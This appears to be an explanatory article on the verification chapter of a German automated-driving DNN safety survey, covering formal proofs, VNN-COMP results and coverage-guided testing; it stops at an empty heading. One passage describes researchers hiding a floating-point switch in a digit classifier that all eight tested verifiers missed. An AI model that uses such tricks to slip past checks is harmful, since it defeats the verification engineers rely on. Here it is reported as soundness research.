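# Formal verification and testing of neural networks in the safety survey by Sebastian Houben and co-authors

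## The survey and what it means by verification

Formal verification and testing are two ways to check whether a trained neural network does what its designers need. In formal verification, engineers try to prove that the network behaves correctly for every input in a stated set. In testing, they run it on chosen inputs and check the outputs. Both methods come from software engineering, where people apply them to hand-written code. A deep neural network (DNN) is harder to check because nobody writes its behaviour down. A training program adjusts its many internal numbers, example by example, until the outputs look right. The older methods therefore need reworking before they can support an argument that a DNN is safe enough to help drive a car.

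*Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021) surveys practical methods for making deep neural networks safer, mostly with automated driving in mind. Its 41 authors came from 16 organisations: four carmakers (Audi, BMW, Opel and Volkswagen), four suppliers (Bosch, Continental, Valeo and ZF), two technology companies, and six universities and research institutes. They posted the survey in April 2021. One chapter, about three pages long, covers verification.

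### Origins and authors

The survey grew out of KI Absicherung (roughly, "safeguarding AI"), a German research project that ran from July 2019 to June 2022. Volkswagen led the consortium. Fraunhofer IAIS, a research institute for data analysis and AI, was co-leader and coordinated the scientific work. The institute's *Safe AI for autonomous driving* lists 24 partners and a budget of 41 million euros, including 19.2 million in federal funding. The partners wanted a method for arguing, with evidence, that an AI function in a highly automated car is safe, and they used pedestrian detection as their test case. Schwalbe (2023), in *Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD*, describes the use case as detection from single frames of camera or LiDAR data (LiDAR measures distance with laser light).

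In the preface to *Deep Neural Networks and Data for Automated Driving* (Fingscheidt, Gottschalk and Houben, 2022), Tim Fingscheidt recalls that when he saw a first draft of the survey, he thought it should be more than a project deliverable. The survey became the first part of that book, followed by 14 chapters of new research. Sebastian Houben, its first author, was then at Fraunhofer IAIS and was one of five people who signed the survey's introduction. He has been a professor at Hochschule Bonn-Rhein-Sieg since October 2021 (H-BRS, *Prof. Dr. Sebastian Houben joins Autonomous Systems Group*, 2021).

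Gesina Schwalbe, then at Continental, signed the opening of the verification chapter. She signed the section "Formal Testing" with Christian Heinzemann and Matthias Woehrle of Bosch. Jonas Löhdefink of Technische Universität Braunschweig and Julia Rosenzweig of Fraunhofer IAIS signed "Black Box Methods". Houben did not sign the chapter. These signatures appear only in the 2021 version, because the editors dropped them from the book.

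Little else important changed in these pages. The chapter's title grew from "Verification" to "Verification and Validation", although its stated focus is still verification. The opening now also points to two later chapters, one on safety cases and one on synthetic test scenes. It no longer includes the useful remark that the methods under "Formal Testing" assume full access to the network's internals in order to measure coverage, while the black-box methods are for cases where nobody has that access. The two signed sections make the same claims in both versions, nearly word for word.

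### A pedestrian detector from the inside

A neuron in a DNN is a small piece of arithmetic. It takes some numbers x₁ to xₙ, multiplies each by a weight, and adds a further number, the bias:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The neuron then passes z through an activation function. For a long time the most common choice was the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which is max(0, z), so negative values become zero and others stay the same. For example, if a neuron has weights 2 and −1 and bias −0.5, the inputs 1 and 0.5 give z = 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, and the neuron outputs 1. If the inputs are swapped, z = 1 − 1 − 0.5 = −0.5, and it outputs 0.

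A layer is a group of neurons that work in parallel on the outputs of the previous layer. The layer computes max(0, Wx + b), entry by entry, where the matrix W holds the neurons' weights and the vector b holds their biases. Without the kink in the ReLU, any stack of layers would reduce to a single linear formula, and no linear formula can pick out a person in a street scene. Networks for images mostly use convolutional layers, in which each neuron takes input from a small patch, often three by three positions, and the layer applies the same weights at every position. During training, a loss function measures how wrong the outputs are on labelled examples, and an optimisation program adjusts the weights and biases to reduce that error.

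A pedestrian detector is a perception network, meaning one that identifies objects in sensor data. Suppose its input is one colour image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, or 6,220,800 numbers in total. Its output is a list of rectangles, called bounding boxes, each with a position, a size and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The car's software keeps the boxes whose score exceeds a threshold. The detector can fail by missing a pedestrian, reporting one who is not there, or putting the box in the wrong place.

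What should engineers require of it? "Detect pedestrians" is too vague to check. In a later chapter of the book edited by Fingscheidt and colleagues, Simon Burton and four co-authors sketch a more exact version, which they call a safety contract. It applies to urban scenes and assumes that the relevant pedestrians measure between 50 and 250 centimetres and stand 3 to 50 metres away. Under those assumptions the detector must do the following in each frame:

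- place the box within 20 centimetres of the true position;
- find the pedestrian whenever other objects hide less than half of them;
- report a confidence of at least 70 per cent for a successful classification.

Burton and his co-authors offer this as an example and say it need not be complete, but it is precise enough to show what the survey's terms mean.

### Verification, validation and the other validation

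Schwalbe takes her terms from ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. The standard defines verification as determining whether given requirements are met, and validation as judging whether those requirements are sufficient and adequate to guarantee safety.

To verify the detector, a team could collect urban images in which a pedestrian stands 3 to 50 metres away and is less than half hidden. They would run the detector on each image and check the box and score against the contract. The detector breaches the contract on any image where it misses the person or misplaces the box. The team takes the numbers in the contract as given.

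Validation checks whether those numbers are adequate. A car at 50 kilometres per hour covers 50 metres in 3.6 seconds, which leaves time to brake. At 100 kilometres per hour it covers them in 1.8 seconds, and an emergency stop on a dry road takes roughly the full 50 metres, even without counting reaction time. The contract may therefore be adequate on a city street but not on a fast road at the city's edge. The rule about hidden pedestrians may also be inadequate. A child who steps out from behind a parked van may stay more than half hidden until very late, and a detector that misses her during that time still meets the contract. Schwalbe notes that validation usually requires extensive testing of the finished product under real operating conditions, because it is meant to catch failures and interactions that the people who wrote the requirements overlooked.

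Machine-learning researchers use "validation" in a much narrower sense, to mean a performance test on a selected dataset. The survey also uses the word this way in its section on hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate, which engineers fix before training), where Seyed Eghbal Ghobadi and Patrick Feifel describe choosing the configuration that does best on a "validation dataset". An engineer who reports that a detector "has been validated" may thus mean only that it scored well on thousands of held-out images. Under ISO 26262's definitions, that test is at most part of verification, and only if someone had set the score as a requirement.

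The difference matters in practice because an average can hide large differences between cases. In *The path to secure AI*, the Lamarr Institute's undated plain-language summary of the survey, Houben and his colleague Michael Mock imagine a system that detects every female pedestrian and no male one. A confidence of 50 per cent on each output could then be correct overall, but it would not indicate the danger to any particular person on the road.

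### Why the chapter turns to testing

Schwalbe counts manual inspection and analysis as part of verification, along with testing, and safety engineers normally use all three on conventional software. If a requirement states that a motor must switch off above 90 degrees, a reviewer can look for the line of code that compares the temperature with 90 and read what happens next.

A reviewer who tries this on the pedestrian detector finds code that multiplies, adds and takes maxima. The code may be faultless, but it would look much the same for a network that classifies photographs of cats, because everything specific to pedestrians is in the weights and biases. Schwalbe explains in the survey's section on interpretable proxies that a human cannot read the reasoning directly from those numbers. A weight of 0.37 in the twelfth layer, for example, has no meaning by itself, because its effect depends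 on the other weights and on the image. She therefore concludes in the verification chapter that people can hardly assess by hand what one processing step contributes to the final behaviour.

Inspection also requires a specification to check the network against. Writing about pixel attribution in the survey, Stephanie Abrecht, Felix Brockherde and Toshika Srivastava observe that DNNs can solve perception problems that nobody can specify in detail, such as detecting a pedestrian. Even a reviewer who fully understood the network would still have no line-by-line description of what a pedestrian looks like.

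Interpretability tools might restore some of what inspection used to offer, but they have limits. An attribution map, for instance, highlights the pixels that mattered most for an output. If the map for a detected pedestrian highlights the pavement instead of the person, something is probably wrong. Abrecht, Brockherde and Srivastava judged in 2021 that such methods still needed much research before they could explain errors robustly. When a map relies on gradients (measures of how the output reacts to each pixel), it is hard to tell whether a strange result comes from a poor network or a poor attribution method. A proxy model, such as a small decision tree that imitates the network, is easier to read. But Heinzemann, Schwalbe and Woehrle warn that proxies do not guarantee fidelity, so a reviewer may approve a proxy that behaves differently from the network.

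Schwalbe's turn to testing is reasonable given all this, at least for the network's internal steps. But it passes over things a person can still inspect, such as the requirements, the training images and their labels. A reviewer who finds no wheelchair users in the training set has learned something important about the detector without examining the network's internals. The survey covers gaps in data separately from verification, in its chapter on datasets.

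### Where verification stands among the methods

"Safety concern" is one of three terms central to the survey. The 2021 version uses it without a formal definition. In the abstract of the book version, Houben and colleagues (2022) define safety concerns as properties that preclude deployment because no argument or experiment can help to assess the remaining risk. Under this demanding definition, a detector would raise a safety concern if nobody could estimate its failure rate, but not if the rate were known and tolerable.

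A safety mechanism is any feasible method of addressing one or more safety concerns, and a safety metric measures how well the mechanism works. One concern is overconfidence, where the detector's scores are too high to rely on. For example, it might give 100 boxes a score of 0.9 when only 70 of them contain a pedestrian. As a mechanism, engineers can rescale the scores after training to match the observed accuracy. The expected calibration error, which summarises the gap between confidence and accuracy, can serve as the metric.

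Nine chapters of the survey describe families of mechanisms.

| Chapter | Problem it addresses | Example of a method |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset optimisation | Data leave out situations that occur on the road | Outlier detection |
| Robust training | Small changes in the input upset the output | Modified loss functions |
| Adversarial attacks | Someone manipulates the input on purpose | Training on manipulated images |
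| Interpretability | People cannot follow how the network reaches its output | Attribution maps |
| Uncertainty | Confidence scores are too high | Calibration |
| Aggregation | One network, or one frame, captures too little | Ensembles of networks |
| Verification | Engineers need to know whether requirements are met | Formal testing, observers |
| Architecture | The design limits accuracy and speed | Multi-task networks |
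| Model compression | The network is too large or slow for a car's hardware | Pruning of weights |

Most of these families of methods are meant to improve the network or its outputs, while verification is mainly used to find shortcomings that the other methods can then address. The families overlap. For example, methods for finding corner cases, inputs on which the network behaves unexpectedly or incorrectly, appear in the dataset chapter although they are a kind of testing. According to the introduction, most mechanisms target only one insufficiency, so a safety argument for a complex system will often need several of them.

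The survey uses "verification" in the broad sense of ISO 26262, which includes proof as one tool. The introduction announces "attempts to reach formal verification", which a computer scientist would take to mean proofs, but Heinzemann, Schwalbe and Woehrle give proof methods only a few sentences. Most of their section covers what they call formal testing, meaning tests with some formalised steps, for example in how engineers generate the test images or check the surroundings of one image. "Black Box Methods" extends verification further, to models that engineers can query but not look inside, and to observers, which are components that monitor a network's inputs and outputs for anything unusual.

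Houben and Mock go further in their summary for the Lamarr Institute, where they describe verification of an AI model as largely a matter of defining, selecting, compiling and maintaining a test dataset. They mention neither proof nor the programs that search for new failures. This is probably a fair description of everyday work. For a pedestrian detector, much of what "pedestrian" means can be checked only against labelled images, so the test result can be no more reliable than the dataset.

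It also blurs the distinction between verification and validation that Schwalbe drew from the standard. Deciding whether the test set should include people in costume, lying in the road or pushing bicycles means deciding what the detector has to cope with. Those decisions are requirements, and whether they are sufficient is a matter for validation. A team could therefore report a complete and successful verification without discussing the harder judgement it made when choosing the pictures.

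## Proving properties of a trained network

Heinzemann, Schwalbe and Woehrle, writing in the survey by Houben and colleagues, give satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) as an example of a proving method. An SMT solver checks whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once. Such a proof first requires a formal description of the property and of the inputs the proof should cover. Heinzemann and colleagues add that proving methods usually have to balance computing time against precision or completeness. Faster methods tend to give looser results, or sometimes no answer.

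### What there is to prove

"Formal Testing" names four typical kinds of property:

- test performance, such as the share of pedestrians that a detector finds in a fixed set of images;
- local robustness, meaning that the output stays correct under all small changes to one input;
- a certain structure in the latent space (the network's internal numbers), for example a recognisable representation of a concept such as "head";
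- logical constraints that link inputs and outputs.

Test performance needs no proof, because a run over the test images settles it. For a property of the latent space, someone first has to interpret the internal numbers. Proof tools mostly deal with local robustness and logical constraints, which fit the same pattern:

for all x in X, f(x) in Y

Here f is the trained network, X is the set of inputs the proof covers, and Y is the set of acceptable outputs. For local robustness, X might contain every image that can be made by changing each colour value in one photograph by at most a small number ε. Y then contains every output in which the correct class has the highest score. A single counterexample, meaning an x in X whose output falls outside Y, refutes the property.

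### Two neurons, worked through

Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and two ReLU neurons:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

An engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. A person can see that y is the absolute value of x, so its maximum is 1, but a program has to work this out from the formula.

An SMT solver searches for a counterexample using the formula, the range of x and y > 1.5, the negation of the desired property. It treats each ReLU as a choice between two cases. If x is zero or more, the first neuron outputs x and the second outputs 0, so y = x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, y = −x, which is also at most 1. Both cases contradict y > 1.5, so no counterexample exists and the property holds.

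Mixed-integer linear programming represents the same choices as variables that can only be 0 or 1. For the first neuron, with output h and choice variable a, the conditions are h ≥ 0, h ≥ x, h ≤ a and h ≤ x + 1 − a. Setting a to 1 forces h = x, and setting it to 0 forces h = 0. The solver maximises y under these conditions and finds a maximum of 1.

Bound propagation avoids the choices by passing whole ranges through the network. The simplest version uses intervals. Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1, so each neuron outputs a value between 0 and 1, and y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove y ≤ 1.5, because the calculation does not track that the two neurons share an input. It includes the case where both output 1, which would need x to be 1 and −1 at once.

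Better tools preserve the connection by using linear bounds. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is never above (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) is never above (1 − x)/2. When the tool adds the two bounds, x cancels out and y ≤ 1 follows without splitting into cases. In a deep network the bounds are rarely this exact, and the slack grows from layer to layer.

Branch and bound combines both ideas. The tool computes bounds and, if they are too loose, splits the problem and computes them again for each part. In the example, splitting on the sign of x makes even the simple interval bounds tight enough. For x from 0 to 1, the first neuron outputs between 0 and 1 and the second outputs 0, so y ≤ 1. For x from −1 to 0, the two neurons swap output ranges and the bound is the same. Both bounds are below 1.5, which completes the proof. In a larger problem, the tool would split only the parts where the property is not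 yet proven.

Exact analysis can take a long time because of undecided neurons, those whose input can be positive or negative somewhere in X. With n undecided neurons, there can be up to 2ⁿ combinations of signs, which is more than a billion for 30 neurons. Many combinations may be impossible (in the example, two neurons would give four combinations, but x and −x cannot both be positive), and good bounds eliminate others early. Still, the problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), who describe a verification toolbox in *NNV3*, give this growth as the reason exact analysis can become intractable for large networks.

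### Sound and complete

A verifier can return "true", "false" or "unknown". In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) call a verifier sound if the property holds whenever the verifier returns "true", and complete if it returns "true" for every property that holds.

Interval bounds without splitting are sound but incomplete, since they leave the true property y ≤ 1.5 undecided. A program that only searches for counterexamples, and returns "true" when it finds none, is unsound because it may approve a false property, though it never rejects a true one. For a safety argument, approving a false property is much worse than returning "unknown", because the team wrongly believes it has a guarantee.

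Completeness also assumes unlimited time. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), PyRAT's developers describe their tool as complete for ReLU networks "given enough time". The competition sets a time limit for every tool, and any engineering project has one too. Heinzemann, Schwalbe and Woehrle had this trade-off in mind.

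### Why images are a harder case

The survey has two objections to full proofs for image networks, and neither is about computing time.

One difficulty is defining X, the set of inputs the proof covers. A safety property only needs to hold for real images, which are a far smaller set than all possible pixel arrays, nearly all of which look like random noise. Nobody has a formula for the set of real images, so an engineer cannot specify it as X. If she uses all pixel arrays instead, the proof will fail on inputs that no camera would ever produce.

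The other problem concerns Y, because "contains a pedestrian" has no formal definition in terms of pixels. Even the safety contract that Burton and his co-authors sketched describes the street scene in metres, not the image. A program that receives 6.2 million colour values would need another perception system to determine whether the contract applies, and that system would itself need checking.

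Heinzemann, Schwalbe and Woehrle make the second point more broadly. In their view, engineers mostly use machine learning for tasks that nobody can specify formally. This objection holds for networks that process camera images, but it goes too far for networks with a few meaningful inputs. ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft on turns to avoid collisions, takes five numbers describing the state of the aircraft, and engineers wrote ten formal properties for it. Some of the resulting checks originally took days or never finished. In the 2026 edition of VNN-COMP, a yearly contest for verification tools, three tools solved all 186 checks within a limit of about two minutes each (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

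Houben and co-authors therefore consider local checks around valid samples more practical. An engineer starts from a real photograph in which a person has labelled a pedestrian. Very small changes to the colour values will not remove the pedestrian, so the human label can replace the missing definition. Starting from a real photograph also ensures that X lies close to at least one real image. A tool can then prove robustness for the whole neighbourhood, or a test program can sample from it.

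Such a proof assumes that the label is right and covers only inputs within the neighbourhood, which is tiny by everyday standards. Several image benchmarks at VNN-COMP 2026 set ε between 1/255 and 8/255 of the brightness range. If a woman in a black coat stands in front of a white wall and moves so that her outline shifts by one pixel, some values along the edge change from nearly white to nearly black, far more than any such ε allows. Even proofs around ten thousand photographs would therefore not cover a photograph of the same woman one step further on.

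### What the tools could solve in 2026

VNN-COMP shows fairly directly how large a network the tools can handle, because the organisers run all tools on hardware of equal cost. Each instance consists of one network, one property and a time limit. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150.

In the 2025 competition, eight teams submitted tools for 25 benchmarks (sets of related instances). The 2026 report lists 13 tools and 30 benchmarks. α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors, won in both years. In the main track of 2026 it solved 3,164 of 3,373 instances, or 94 per cent. A new entry, vibecheck, came second with 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

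Four of the benchmarks are most relevant to camera perception. The table gives the results of α,β-CROWN, which no other tool beat on any of them.

| Benchmark | Values per input | Instances | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO (object detection) | 8,112 | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Traffic signs | 2,700 to 12,288 | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG16 (image classification) | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
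| Collins Aerospace | about 1.2 million | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The YOLO result is the closest to a pedestrian detector, and 66 proofs out of 72 is impressive. But the network is a simplified version of YOLOv2. Its designers replaced the backbone, the large part that extracts features from the image, with a much smaller network and trained it on manipulated images to make it more robust. Its input is a colour image of 52 by 52 pixels, while a full-HD image has about 767 times as many values. The property also requires only that at least one box still report the same object with sufficient confidence, so a detector could satisfy it and also report several pedestrians who are not there.

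The tools proved nothing about the traffic-sign networks, mainly because the property was false in most cases. The networks are binarised, which means that most of their weights can only be −1 or 1. The best of them classifies 96 per cent of German test signs correctly, yet α,β-CROWN found a small input change that broke the property in 36 of 45 cases. Engineers can use this information, which test accuracy would not have revealed. The tools fell short only on the other nine cases, which they left unsolved.

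Size alone no longer rules out a proof, even for VGG16, which has 138 million weights and biases. The properties in the VGG16 benchmark range from changes to a single pixel to changes across the whole image. The number of neurons a perturbation leaves undecided matters more than the network's size, and it depends on how far the inputs may vary and how the network was trained. The CCTSDB-YOLO benchmark also illustrates this, since only two input numbers vary in it and four tools solved all 39 instances, with 11 proofs and 28 counterexamples.

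The Collins Aerospace network is the only one of the four with an input approaching the size of a camera image. Four tools found counterexamples for all six instances. These results do not show that anyone could prove a property at this scale, because a counterexample requires only one bad input, while a proof must cover every input.

The success rates probably slightly overstate how well the tools would do on industrial networks. Teams propose the benchmarks, the participants vote on which ones enter the main track, and a benchmark usually has to run within about six hours. Networks that are easy to verify can also be less accurate. One 2026 benchmark uses classifiers trained specifically for provable robustness on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. With ε at 8/255, its standard-width network classified 57 per cent of the test images correctly, and the tool could certify only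 35 per cent, rates too low for a carmaker to accept in a pedestrian detector.

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but the tools do not yet have to supply proofs that a separate program could check. Ladner and colleagues name requiring such proofs as a longer-term goal. In the main track, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. For one of them, most of these failures came from a late bug in how it wrote out its counterexamples.

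### Probability instead of proof

Semantic segmentation networks, which assign every pixel to a class such as road or pedestrian, are even harder to verify because a proof has to cover all pixels at once. Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, conclude that existing deterministic methods do not scale to such networks, and offer a guarantee based on sampling instead.

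Their method starts from one image and a range of perturbations, such as darkening selected bright pixels. The program draws 4,000 perturbed versions at random, runs the network on them and builds a region around the outputs. It then draws 8,000 more and measures how far each output lies from the region. It widens the region by the second-largest of these distances as a safety margin. A pixel counts as robust if its original class has the highest score everywhere in the widened region.

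With these numbers, a further random perturbation has at least a 99.9 per cent probability of producing an output inside the region. The confidence in that statement is 99.7 per cent, since the 8,000 samples might have been unrepresentative. The calculation took 18 minutes on average for street scenes of 960 by 720 pixels. A simpler version, with 99 per cent coverage, took three and a half minutes for images of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels and a network with 66 million parameters.

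So the method works on images as large as those from real cameras, which the proofs in the competition did not. But its guarantee holds only for perturbations drawn at random from the distribution that the engineer chose. Perturbations caused by an attacker or by low sun on a wet road are not drawn this way. The remaining 0.1 per cent could include a perturbation that makes the network miss a pedestrian. Like a local proof, the result applies to only one image at a time.

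### Describing the scene instead of the pixels

Other researchers have tried to choose a better set X. In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) replace the neighbourhood of small colour changes with the set of images a camera would take from slightly different positions or angles. For a flat object such as a traffic sign, an exact formula (a homography) maps each pixel in the new view to a point in the old one.

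This set is very different from the usual neighbourhood. If a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels turns by 10 degrees, the point at the centre of the new image was about 176 pixels from the centre of the old one. An ε large enough to cover this shift would also include a vast number of meaningless images.

The method expresses the brightness of each pixel as a function of the camera angle and fits straight lines above and below it at sampled angles. The function could still cross a line between samples, so the method calculates a limit on how fast the brightness can change, works out the largest possible crossing, and moves the line by that amount. The lines then bound the brightness at every angle in the range, and a standard verifier can use these bounds. When Durand and colleagues applied the method to networks from VNN-COMP, they found systematic weaknesses to changes of perspective.

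The method assumes that the lens is known and that nothing passes in front of the object. If the camera only rotates about its centre, the formula holds for any scene, including one with pedestrians. If the camera changes position, near and distant things shift by different amounts in the image and the formula is exact only for flat surfaces, so the method suits signs and road markings much better than people.

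A more radical approach uses a second network to generate the images. In one VNN-COMP benchmark, a generator takes a distance and four other numbers and produces a picture of a vehicle at that distance. Another network estimates the distance from the picture, and the property to prove is that the estimate stays close to the requested value. X and Y are now simple ranges of numbers with a physical meaning, which in principle answers both of the survey's objections. The best tools solved 20 of 21 instances, proving the property in eight and finding counterexamples in 12. But the pictures measure at most 64 by 64 pixels, and a proof covers only pictures the generator can produce, so it does not apply to fog if the generator never produces a vehicle in fog.

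### The network that runs in the car

A correct proof may concern a slightly different network from the one in the vehicle, because verifiers model the network with exact real numbers, while computers round. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0, because the format cannot represent 16,777,217. In 64-bit arithmetic, the same sum gives 1. The 32-bit result is also 1 if the computer subtracts before it adds the 1. Graphics processors may add numbers in an order that changes with the hardware, the software library or the number of images they process together.

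Szász and colleagues used this to hide a switch in a network that recognises handwritten digits. One version classified 98 per cent of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic but 0.1 per cent in 32-bit arithmetic. All eight well-known verifiers they tried, including relatives of α,β-CROWN, missed the switch in the precision test and in the hardest test of ordering, although their bounds on the ideal network were sound.

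Someone had to plant these switches deliberately, and the hardest ordering switch did not go off in any environment the researchers tried. In an ordinary detector, rounding is more likely to matter when a score is very near the threshold. The organisers of VNN-COMP had a milder form of this problem, because a counterexample near the boundary can be valid on one system and invalid on another. In 2026 they chose a single software version for checking, but they admit that this only makes the results reproducible and does not determine which answer is right.

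Szász and colleagues think that a practically sound verifier will need strong assumptions about the computer that runs the network. If the hardware always adds in the same order, bound propagation can follow that order and use the same rounding. For a car, the team would also have to verify the compressed network, whose weights are stored with fewer bits. Tumlin and colleagues can already include some of this rounding. They allowed every weight in one layer of a digit classifier to vary by about as much as 8-bit storage would change it, and verified 69 of 100 images, compared with 13 for an earlier method. Their toolbox does not yet model the fixed-point arithmetic that a compressed network may use.

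## Testing by coverage and by search

A local proof covers only a tiny neighbourhood around one photograph, so most of the evidence about a pedestrian detector has to come from running it on test images. Engineers use coverage criteria to find missing tests and to decide when to stop testing, as Heinzemann, Schwalbe and Woehrle explain in the survey.

### What a test set can cover

The most intuitive kind of coverage uses features of the scene that people can name. For the detector, a team might list the lighting (day, dusk or night), the distance (three bands), the clothing (light or dark) and whether something partly hides the pedestrian. These features have 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 combinations. If no test image shows a partly hidden person in dark clothes 40 metres away at night, the team knows to collect one. It can stop once every combination has enough images. The result is easy to interpret,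 but it doesn't show whether the tests cover features missing from the list, such as umbrellas.

A team can also look for gaps in a latent space, either the detector's own or that of a proxy such as an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the image from them. Similar images usually get similar numbers, so a region of the space with no test images may point to a gap that nobody thought of. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) describes a coverage criterion of this kind whose values correlate strongly with fault detection. But an empty region may be hard to interpret, and an autoencoder's compression can remove a distant pedestrian who takes up only a few dozen pixels.

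The third approach is based on neurons and their interactions. It borrows from white-box software testing, in which testers measure how much of a program's code their tests execute. The team records which of the detector's neurons respond to each test image and looks for neurons that never respond. This requires no list of features, but the team can't tell from an unresponsive neuron which picture to take next.

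### Neuron coverage

In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) introduced neuron coverage because code coverage reveals almost nothing about a DNN. They ran ten random test inputs through each of 15 networks. The inputs executed every line of code but activated at most 34 per cent of the neurons, and less than 4 per cent in three networks that steer a car.

Let N be the set of neurons, T the set of test inputs and out(n, x) the output of neuron n for input x. With an activation threshold t, neuron coverage is

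NC(T) = |{n ∈ N : out(n, x) > t for at least one x ∈ T}| / |N|

Suppose a network has four neurons. Image A activates neurons 1 and 3, and image B activates neurons 2 and 3. Together they activate three of the four neurons, so coverage is 3/4.

A neuron counts as covered if at least one input activates it. The formula printed in *DeepXplore* requires every input to activate it, which would give a coverage of 1/4 here, since only neuron 3 responds to both images. Under that formula, adding tests could never raise coverage. The accompanying text makes clear that one input is enough, and *RobOT* (2021), a later paper on testing for robustness, defines coverage that way.

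A coverage of 3/4 doesn't measure how neurons behave together. Four neurons form six pairs, and each pair has four on/off combinations, which makes 24. Images A and B produce only 11 of them. Neurons 3 and 4 each stay in the same state across both images, so their pair contributes one combination, while the other five pairs contribute two each. If the network fails only when neurons 1 and 2 are both on, these tests will miss the failure.

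### Comparing several networks

Coverage measures a test set but does not produce the tests. Search-based testing is the software engineering term for generating tests automatically by optimisation or guided search. The survey's verification chapter does not use this term, but it fits most of the test generators described there and in the section on corner cases.

DeepXplore searches for images on which several networks disagree. This is differential testing, and it needs no human labels. The program works as follows:

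1. It takes an image that all the networks classify in the same way.
2. It picks one network j at random, and a neuron n that no test has activated yet.
3. It calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the objective below.
4. It changes the image in the direction that raises the objective (gradient ascent) and repeats this until network j disagrees with the others.

objective = Σₖ≠ⱼ Fₖ(x) − λ₁Fⱼ(x) + λ₂fₙ(x)

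Here Fₖ(x) is the score that network k gives to the original class, and fₙ(x) is the output of neuron n. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between disagreement and coverage. Suppose three detectors each give a pedestrian a score of 0.9. With λ₁ = 1, the first two terms add up to 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.9 = 0.9. If a darker image changes the scores to 0.85, 0.8 and 0.3, the sum rises to 0.85 + 0.8 − 0.3 = 1.35. At a threshold of 0.5, the third detector then misses the pedestrian.

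Without limits, the program could turn the image into noise, so Pei and colleagues allowed only certain changes, such as making the whole image brighter or darker, or adding small black rectangles that resemble dirt on the lens. Starting from 2,000 images for each of the three driving networks, they found between 1,720 and 1,930 disagreements per network. In one case, a slightly darker image made a network steer right, into a guardrail, instead of left.

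DeepXplore cannot find a mistake that all its networks make. Pei and colleagues consider this a minor problem because developers usually build and train their networks independently. Heinzemann, Schwalbe and Woehrle mention the shared weaknesses but write that DeepXplore trains its networks on independent datasets. In the original experiments, however, Pei and colleagues trained all three driving networks on the same dataset, released by the online school Udacity, and all three digit classifiers on the same images. Only their introductory example, with two networks that distinguish cars from faces, assumes different data.

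The error matters because networks that learn from the same images may well share the same gaps. Even independent data may not help much. In another chapter of the book edited by Fingscheidt and colleagues, Hanno Gottschalk and two co-authors show that networks trained for the same vision task make strongly correlated errors even when their data and design are independent. If no training set contains people in carnival costumes, three detectors can all miss the same person, and DeepXplore will not detect the error.

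### Transforming images

DeepTest, a tool for testing networks that steer a car, needs only one network. It changes an image in a way that should have a known effect on the output, then checks whether the output is as expected. Testers call this expected connection a metamorphic relation. For example, a change in contrast should not affect the steering angle, as Alexander Pohl and three co-authors explain in the survey's section on corner cases.

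DeepTest uses linear transformations such as changes in brightness and contrast, affine ones such as shifts and rotations, and convolutional ones such as blur. For the pedestrian detector, brightening the image slightly should not move the box, and shifting the image 20 pixels to the left should move the box 20 pixels to the left. The relation needs a tolerance because hardly any detector will return exactly the expected numbers. The tolerance must be loose enough to avoid many false alarms but tight enough to reveal real errors.

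The transformed image must also remain a valid test, so Heinzemann and his co-authors require both the image and its metadata to be valid after the change. If the shift pushes the pedestrian out of the frame, the old label is wrong and the detector should report nobody. A strong blur may make the figure unrecognisable even to a human. A program can use the box coordinates to check whether a shift is valid, but someone has to decide how much blur or artificial rain is realistic.

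### Solving and mutating

Concolic testing combines concrete runs with symbolic reasoning. The tool runs the network on an actual input, picks an unmet coverage goal and uses a solver to find a nearby input that meets it. In the two-neuron network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) from the previous section, the test x = 0.5 activates only the first neuron. Activating the second requires −x > 0, and the closest solutions lie just below zero, for example x = −0.01. The tool runs the network on this value, confirms that the second neuron is active and moves on to the next goal.

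For images, the version that Heinzemann and his co-authors describe defines "nearby" by a limit on the change in pixel values. This keeps the new image recognisable but restricts the search. If only a very different street scene would activate a certain neuron, the tool will not find that scene from its starting photograph.

Fuzzing relies on trial and error. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual loop. A program picks an image from a pool, mutates it, runs the network on it and measures coverage, then uses the result to choose which images to mutate next and how. The loop ends when coverage reaches a target or the computing budget runs out.

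The survey cites two such tools without naming them. TensorFuzz treats an input as new if the resulting neuron outputs are far enough from all those it has stored. DLFuzz combines fuzzing with a form of differential testing. It looks for small changes to an image that activate more neurons and move the network's output away from its output for the original, so it needs no second network for comparison.

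### Searching in a simulator

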